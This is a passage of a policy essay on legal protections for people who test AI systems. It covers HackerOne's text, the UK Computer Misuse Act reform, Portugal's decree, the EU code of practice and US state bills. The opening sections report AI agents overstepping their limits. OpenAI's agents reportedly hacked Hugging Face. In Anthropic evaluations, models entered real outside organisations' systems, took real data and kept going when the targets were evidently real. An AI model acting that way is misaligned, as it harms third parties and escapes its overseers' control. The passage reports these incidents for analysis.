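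On 29 September, a public-interest legal non-profit sued OpenAI anyway in a California state court, alleging that the company had known its agents were out of control (Atkins, 2026, *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says*). The non-profit argues in its complaint that "OpenAI is responsible for the conduct of its agents", and OpenAI says the case is without merit (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again*).

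In November California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued as well. According to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, he alleged that poorly secured testing had created a public nuisance and broken the state's unfair competition law, and he called the Hugging Face attack one of 80 known incidents. OpenAI replied that he was singling it out over a problem that every major lab had identified. Both cases show that others can sue even if the company whose systems were entered has forgiven the intrusion or promised not to sue.

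OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic reported in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) that its models had entered the systems of three outside organisations. Each model was meant to find a piece of secret information in a fictional company's systems. The prompts stated that the models had no internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the firm that ran the test environment, had left them connected. One fictional company shared its name with a real website, and the model took several hundred rows of data from the real company's database. Another model entered the systems of a security company that was not its target.

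Anthropic and Irregular had both consented to the exercise, but neither could consent for the three organisations. HackerOne's text would not have helped even if all three had adopted it, because the models were trying to complete an exercise, not to make anyone's AI system safer.

Anthropic notified Irregular and the affected organisations on 27 July, three days after it identified the incidents. The two affected organisations it could reach at first had not noticed anything. In August it found a fourth incident, from January, which its first search had missed. By September Anthropic had notified everyone affected and engaged METR, an independent evaluation organisation, to investigate all four.

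Anthropic also changed its explanation. In July it thought the incidents were closer to operational failures than to model failures. In September it concluded that the models had read the evidence in ways that justified carrying on, and had been reckless in pursuing their task.

None of the four prompts had said which systems were in scope. This omission seems to have had the most effect on Claude Opus 4.7, which identified the company as real but treated it as part of the exercise. When Anthropic reran parts of that test with added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead much less often.

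Anthropic now asks outside organisations that test its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to state the scope in every prompt, including the targets, permitted actions and limits on network use. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (Anthropic, 2026) recommends writing these limits as instructions, such as telling the model not to use the internet, rather than as claims about the environment, which may be false.

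Clear instructions may not be enough for every model. In Anthropic's reruns, Claude Mythos 5 carried on even when changes to the record made it clearer that the systems were real, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. In a simulated version of the exercise, it was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time, against about 30 per cent for two newer models. Anthropic therefore also asks evaluators to check before each test that the environment is sealed, monitor the model throughout, and end the exercise if the model goes out of scope.

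## Can legislation settle what a company's promise cannot?

A law can bind prosecutors, as well as companies that have promised a tester nothing. But most of the laws and drafts in 2026 dealt with conventional security research, and several applied only to criminal cases. The insulin researcher mainly risks a contract claim or a closed account, so few of these laws and drafts would help her much.

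### Who can ignore a private promise

A prosecutor who thinks a tester went beyond her permission can still charge her, whatever the adopter promised. US prosecutors also have a new reason to look at tests that involve AI. In June 2026 the president signed Executive Order 14,409, which directs the Attorney General to prioritise cases against anyone who uses AI to "illegally access or damage a computer without authorization", according to Mondaq's *AI Authentication Management*. The order poses little risk to someone who types prompts into her own account, but more to a tester whose AI agent strays from an adopter's chatbot into a supplier's server.

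Companies that adopt nothing leave a bigger gap. In July 2023 leading AI companies pledged at the White House to "incent third-party discovery and reporting of issues and vulnerabilities". In February 2025 Stanford HAI judged that they had carried out this pledge unevenly. Klyman and colleagues, who took the idea of a safe harbour to Congress in 2024, reported that several companies would not change their policies until the government compelled them to. This is probably the best argument for legislation, since the companies that least want outsiders testing their systems are also the least likely to act voluntarily.

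### Britain's defence for 300 people

The UK's main anti-hacking law, the Computer Misuse Act 1990, makes unauthorised access to a computer a crime and has no specific defence for researchers. In December 2025 the security minister, Dan Jarvis, promised a statutory defence, which is a protection written into law that a defendant can rely on in court. The government then included reform of the Act in the King's Speech of May 2026, its annual list of planned laws. The Record's *UK plans for cybercrime law reform would protect almost no one* described the defence from the accounts of people briefed on it, so the eventual bill may differ. By their account:

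- it would cover only the scanning of systems that face the internet;
- the researcher would have to stop as soon as she identified a vulnerability;
- she would have to do the work herself, without directing anyone else to do it;
- she would have to be a British national with accreditation from the UK Cyber Security Council.

The insulin researcher does no scanning and has no accreditation, so the defence would not cover her. Even if it did, a company could still sue her or close her account, because the defence protects people only from conviction.

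The duty to stop would suit AI testing poorly even if Parliament extended the defence beyond scanning. Industry professionals told The Record that system owners routinely want proof that a vulnerability is real before they act. An AI tester has to repeat a prompt to get that proof, because a model may answer differently each time. OpenAI's Safety Bug Bounty, for example, requires an attack to work at least half the time, which a tester cannot establish with one attempt.

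The people briefed on the plans also said the plans took no account of AI agents. A tester who uses an agent to probe a system might not count as doing the work herself. An industry comment in Computer Weekly listed agentic red teaming among the activities that put British researchers at risk of criminal liability under the current Act.

Officials estimate that about 300 people hold the required accreditation. *Policy Pulse* (2026), a newsletter from disclose.io, compared this with 69,600 "researchers", which would mean the defence covers 0.4 per cent of them. But in the UK government's *Cyber security sectoral analysis 2026* (2026), 69,600 is the number of full-time-equivalent jobs in the whole cyber security sector. That presumably includes many managers and salespeople who do no testing, so the proportion of working researchers who qualify could be higher. The figure also leaves out hobbyists,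 most academics and everyone abroad, nearly all of whom would get no protection.

Jen Ellis, a policy consultant who advises the British government, told The Record that tying the defence to qualifications would "criminalise the individual, not the act". If two people ran the same scan with the same care, only the one with the qualifications would have a defence.

The government worries that a broad defence would give criminals legal cover. Industry groups reply that Germany, France, the Netherlands, Belgium and the United States have less restrictive rules and that none has reported trouble prosecuting cybercriminals. This is some evidence against the worry, although a government might not notice or report cases it never prosecuted.

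The CyberUp Campaign, which lobbies for reform, wants a defence based mainly on conduct. Under its framework, as Computer Weekly's *CYBERUK ’26* (2026) describes it, the benefits of the work must outweigh the potential harms, the researcher must take all reasonable steps to reduce the risks, and her intent also counts. Such a defence could cover many more people than the government's, but a researcher would find it harder to know in advance whether she qualified, because a court would weigh the benefits and harms afterwards.

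Reform has been slow. According to RUSI, a British defence think tank, the home secretary announced a review in May 2021, cross-party amendments failed in the House of Lords in 2022, and a review by Sir Patrick Vallance recommended a statutory defence in 2023. In January 2025 Vallance, by then a minister, rejected further amendments because they could "inadvertently create a loophole". In February 2026 the opposition proposed a clause that would only have required the government to review the need for a defence within a year of the bill becoming law (TheyWorkForYou, *New Clause 18*, 2026). The clause's supporters withdrew it after ministers gave assurances, according to the CyberUp Campaign's *Latest News* (2026). In July the government was still promising to reform the Act in a forthcoming National Security Bill.

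### Portugal, Latvia and Germany

Portugal has gone further with a 2025 decree that also put an EU cyber security directive into national law. It exempts good-faith security work from punishment, even when the owner has not given permission, if the researcher meets certain conditions. According to Computer Weekly, researchers may act only to find vulnerabilities and must report them immediately. They must not do harm, for instance by flooding a system with traffic or installing malware, and within ten days of the fix they must delete any data they obtained.

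These conditions resemble HackerOne's, but they apply even if the system's owner has adopted no such terms, which helps someone who finds a hole in the website of a company she has never dealt with. The insulin researcher could meet all of them if a chatbot's bad medical advice counted as a vulnerability, but that seems unlikely under a law about cyber security. Like the British plan, the Portuguese exemption concerns punishment, so it would probably not affect the company's contract with her.

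*Running With Scissors* (2026), the disclose.io blog, reported in August that Latvia was taking comments on a draft safe harbour that "protects outcomes, not intent". Presumably, protection would depend on what the tester did and caused, regardless of the tester's reasons.

An investigator who finds a leak in a chatbot while gathering evidence for a lawsuit fails most definitions of good faith because of his purpose. Under such an outcome rule, he could pass if he harmed nobody and told the company promptly. A well-meaning tester who accidentally crashed a hospital's server might fail, although HackerOne's text would probably protect her if she had planned carefully.

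If a law judged testers only by results, a company could no longer avoid its promise by questioning a critic's purpose. Outcomes are also easier to prove than motives. But a tester cannot be sure of the outcome before she starts, and for jailbreaks it may also be hard to say what the outcome was. If she reports a prompt privately and it leaks from the company's own inbox, a sensible rule would not hold her responsible, but a law based only on results would need an explicit exception for this.

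According to disclose.io, Germany's draft reform would order the BSI, the national cyber security agency, to hand zero-days to the BND, the foreign intelligence service. Zero-days are flaws that the software's maker does not yet know about. Researchers report flaws to get them fixed, and an intelligence service may want to leave them open, so the change could well discourage reports to the BSI. CyberUp nonetheless counts Germany among the countries that already protect security researchers, with Australia, Belgium, France, Hong Kong, Malta, Portugal and the United States. The list mixes different kinds of protection, since the American one is only a policy on whom to prosecute.

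### The EU's code of practice

The *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, which the European Commission published in July 2025, comes closer to protecting people who test AI models. The code is voluntary and helps companies show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Its safety chapter covers the most advanced models, which the Act treats as posing systemic risk.

Companies that sign this chapter agree to give independent external evaluators access to such models. They also promise not to retaliate against these evaluators, legally or technically, for testing a model or publishing the results. In return, evaluators must not deliberately disrupt the model, misuse personal data or threaten the company with their findings, and they must follow its disclosure procedure. The company can normally delay publication by no more than 30 business days.

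The ban on technical retaliation is valuable because it should cover account suspensions, which HackerOne's text leaves out. The 30-day limit also gives a tester a date for publishing. However, the promise covers evaluators the company has given access, so an outsider with an ordinary account would probably have to apply first. The chapter concentrates on dangers such as biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control over AI, and bad advice about insulin is not obviously among them. An evaluator whose account a signatory closed could complain to the EU's AI Office, but she probably could not sue on the basis of the code alone.

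### Ten bills in American states

In August 2026 disclose.io reviewed ten AI bills from seven US states in *What Ten State AI Bills Mean for Security Research*. Four had become law, in California, Illinois, New York and Connecticut. They impose duties on large developers, such as publishing safety frameworks, assessing catastrophic risks and reporting incidents. None of the ten makes researchers liable or gives them a safe harbour.

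The review is mostly about people who use an AI model as a tool for testing something else. Suppose a hospital hires a consultant to test its network, and she asks a chatbot to help interpret a scan. Michigan's bill would require the chatbot's developer to plan for a cyberattack "conducted by or assisted by a foundation model", and it does not distinguish between an attacker and a consultant who has permission. That duty would give the developer another reason to refuse to help her.

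As disclose.io acknowledges, this effect is an inference. The bills concern disasters, with thresholds such as 100 deaths or serious injuries or a billion dollars of damage, and no authorised test causes harm near that scale. Developers were also refusing such requests before any of the bills existed. When Hugging Face investigated the break-in by OpenAI's agents, the guardrails on commercial models blocked its staff's first attempts at analysis, so they switched to a model they could run on their own servers.

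Connecticut's law has the best wording. It counts access to a computer as a cyberattack only if the access is unauthorised or exceeds its authorisation, and also corrupts data or systems or makes them unusable. The hospital has authorised the consultant, so her test is not a cyberattack, and the developer need not treat it as a catastrophic risk in its safety framework.

Connecticut's definition falls some way short of a safe harbour. It settles what the developer has to plan for, but the developer can still refuse the consultant's requests or close her account. It also depends on permission that somebody has already given. The hospital gave the consultant permission, but the chatbot's owner has given the insulin researcher none. The researcher's test is not a cyberattack anyway, because it damages no data or system. To protect her, a law would have to declare good-faith testing authorised,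 or forbid the developer to act against her for doing it.

disclose.io suggests adding a sentence to each bill to make clear that it does not require developers to restrict good-faith security research on systems that the user is authorised to test. This would change no one's legal duties, but a developer's lawyers could cite it when an auditor asked why the company allowed such requests. The sentence would help the consultant. It would do nothing for outsiders who test the model itself.

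Some of these measures also favour institutions. New York's law exempts accredited universities doing academic AI research from developers' duties, but not independent researchers. In a January 2025 draft, the US standards agency NIST suggested giving "verified organizations and developers" access to a model's ability to find vulnerabilities before other users get it. The same draft recommends a safe harbour for outside safety researchers who act in good faith, which is closer to what the insulin researcher needs. But the guidance is voluntary, and NIST had not published a final version by August 2026.

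### Proposals for Congress

Klyman and colleagues made two proposals to Congress in 2024. One was to extend a Defense Department bug bounty from security vulnerabilities to "unsafe model behaviors". This would need little new law, since Congress had already ordered the bounty, but it would cover only models that the department was building into its own work.

Their more ambitious proposal concerned the Platform Accountability and Transparency Act, a bill with a safe harbour for research on social media. They thought the wording probably left out AI services and asked Congress to include them. Of the American proposals, this would do the most for the insulin researcher, because it would protect her even at companies that had adopted no protections of their own. Her finding would probably not have to count as a security flaw for her to be protected.

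They also argued that more safety testing brings no additional risk, because foreign adversaries would find the flaws anyway. That is too strong. A well-funded intelligence service might find a given jailbreak without help, but a lone criminal might not, and could benefit if a tester's prompt leaked. Their better defence of the proposal is that a safe harbour protects only people who follow strict rules.

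The FRONTIER Act, introduced in the House in July 2026, could undo some of the states' work. It would stop states from imposing new substantive obligations on AI developers in the subjects it covers, and disclose.io found nothing in it about security research. If it passed unchanged, Connecticut's definition might lose its effect with no federal definition to replace it. The House had not scheduled a hearing by late August.

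### Reach, speed and borders

The table compares the main routes with HackerOne's text.

| Route | Who could use it | Flaws other than security | Whom it binds |
|---|---|---|---|
| HackerOne's AI text | Anyone who meets its conditions | Yes | Companies that adopt it |
| UK plan | About 300 accredited people | No | Criminal courts |
| Portugal's law | Good-faith researchers who meet its conditions | Probably not | Prosecutors and criminal courts |
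| EU code of practice | Evaluators to whom a company gives access | Yes, for severe risks | Companies that sign it |
| 2024 proposal on AI platforms | Good-faith researchers | Yes | All the platforms it covers, if Congress passed it |

No route already in force both binds unwilling companies and clearly covers testing for harmful answers. This is partly because legislators have had decades to think about hacking, while testing chatbots for bad advice only became common after 2022.

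Private drafters can respond faster than legislators. HackerOne published its Gold Standard in 2022 and its AI text just over three years later, while the British government has been considering one defence since 2021. If HackerOne wanted to protect tests for bias against people who do not use a system, it could add a few words to its text this month. But an adopter can also drop the text, so a tester in the middle of a long study might prefer a slower law that the company cannot withdraw.

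A national statute also protects a tester only under that country's law, whereas a company's permission can help her in several countries. Suppose a tester in Leeds finds that a Lisbon company's chatbot will show her other customers' conversations. She opens one to confirm the flaw, then reports it. Portugal may decline to punish her, but the British defence would not help her, because she did more than scan. If the company had adopted HackerOne's text, she could argue in both countries that her access was authorised, and the British offence requires unauthorised access. A British judge would still have to decide what the company's statement covered. Some British firms already route sensitive research through countries with clearer laws, according to The Record, but a person working alone can hardly do that.

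Countries are unlikely to harmonise their rules soon. The UN Cybercrime Convention needs 40 ratifications and had three in June 2026. According to disclose.io, civil-society groups also doubt that the convention is compatible with good-faith disclosure.

A narrow law might therefore work better than an ambitious one. It could provide that breaking a company's terms does not, by itself, support a lawsuit against a tester who used her own account, harmed nobody and reported what she found. Only legislation can impose this protection on a company that refuses to promise it. Companies would still decide which reports to reward.

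Account suspensions are harder to legislate for, because a company has to be able to cut off a suspicious user at once. Requiring the company to give reasons and hear an appeal would be more realistic than banning suspensions.

### How a private text might become law

HackerOne hopes its AI text will help change official policy. Ilona Cohen, its chief legal and policy officer, told CyberScoop that the AI industry should repeat the groundwork that led to the Justice Department's 2022 policy on security research. By her account, years of advocacy persuaded the department that independent researchers were an asset. HackerOne had already asked the department to explain how the policy applies to AI systems.

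The precedent supports advocacy more clearly than private texts. Later in 2022 HackerOne put the same definition of good faith into its Gold Standard, so the wording moved from a public rule into a private text. Companies had been publishing safe harbours for several years by then, which may have helped to reassure the department, but HackerOne's account does not separate their effect from that of lobbying.

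Adoption could still help legislators by giving them evidence. British ministers fear a loophole but currently have to guess how many criminals would use it. If several hundred companies adopted HackerOne's text and published how many people had invoked it, how many of those the company thought were impostors, and what happened next, ministers could make an estimate from the data. The companies would be self-selected, though, and the figures would leave out those most worried about impostors.

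Wide adoption of the standard might also prevent legislation or weaken it. A minister could point to the badges and say that the industry had solved the problem, leaving testers without protection at companies that had refused to adopt the standard. Or a legislature might copy the text with its weaknesses, such as the condition that makes the main promises depend on a report. A clause like that might then stay in the law for ten years before parliament returned to it, although a company using the standard could correct it in an afternoon.

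Governments have some influence even without passing a law. In July 2026, the US security agencies CISA and the NSA joined agencies from the UK, the Netherlands and Japan in issuing guidance for technology vendors on running a vulnerability disclosure programme. According to *Running With Scissors*, the guidance includes safe-harbour language. It isn't binding, but a hesitant company lawyer can cite it. Britain has therefore endorsed private safe harbours, although its own criminal law offers researchers no equivalent.

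Public purchasing could go further. Klyman and colleagues note that the US government will be a major customer for AI systems. An agency could refuse to buy a chatbot unless its maker had published a safe harbour covering tests for harmful answers as well as security flaws. This would affect many large developers, though not companies with no interest in government work, and an agency could start with its next contract.
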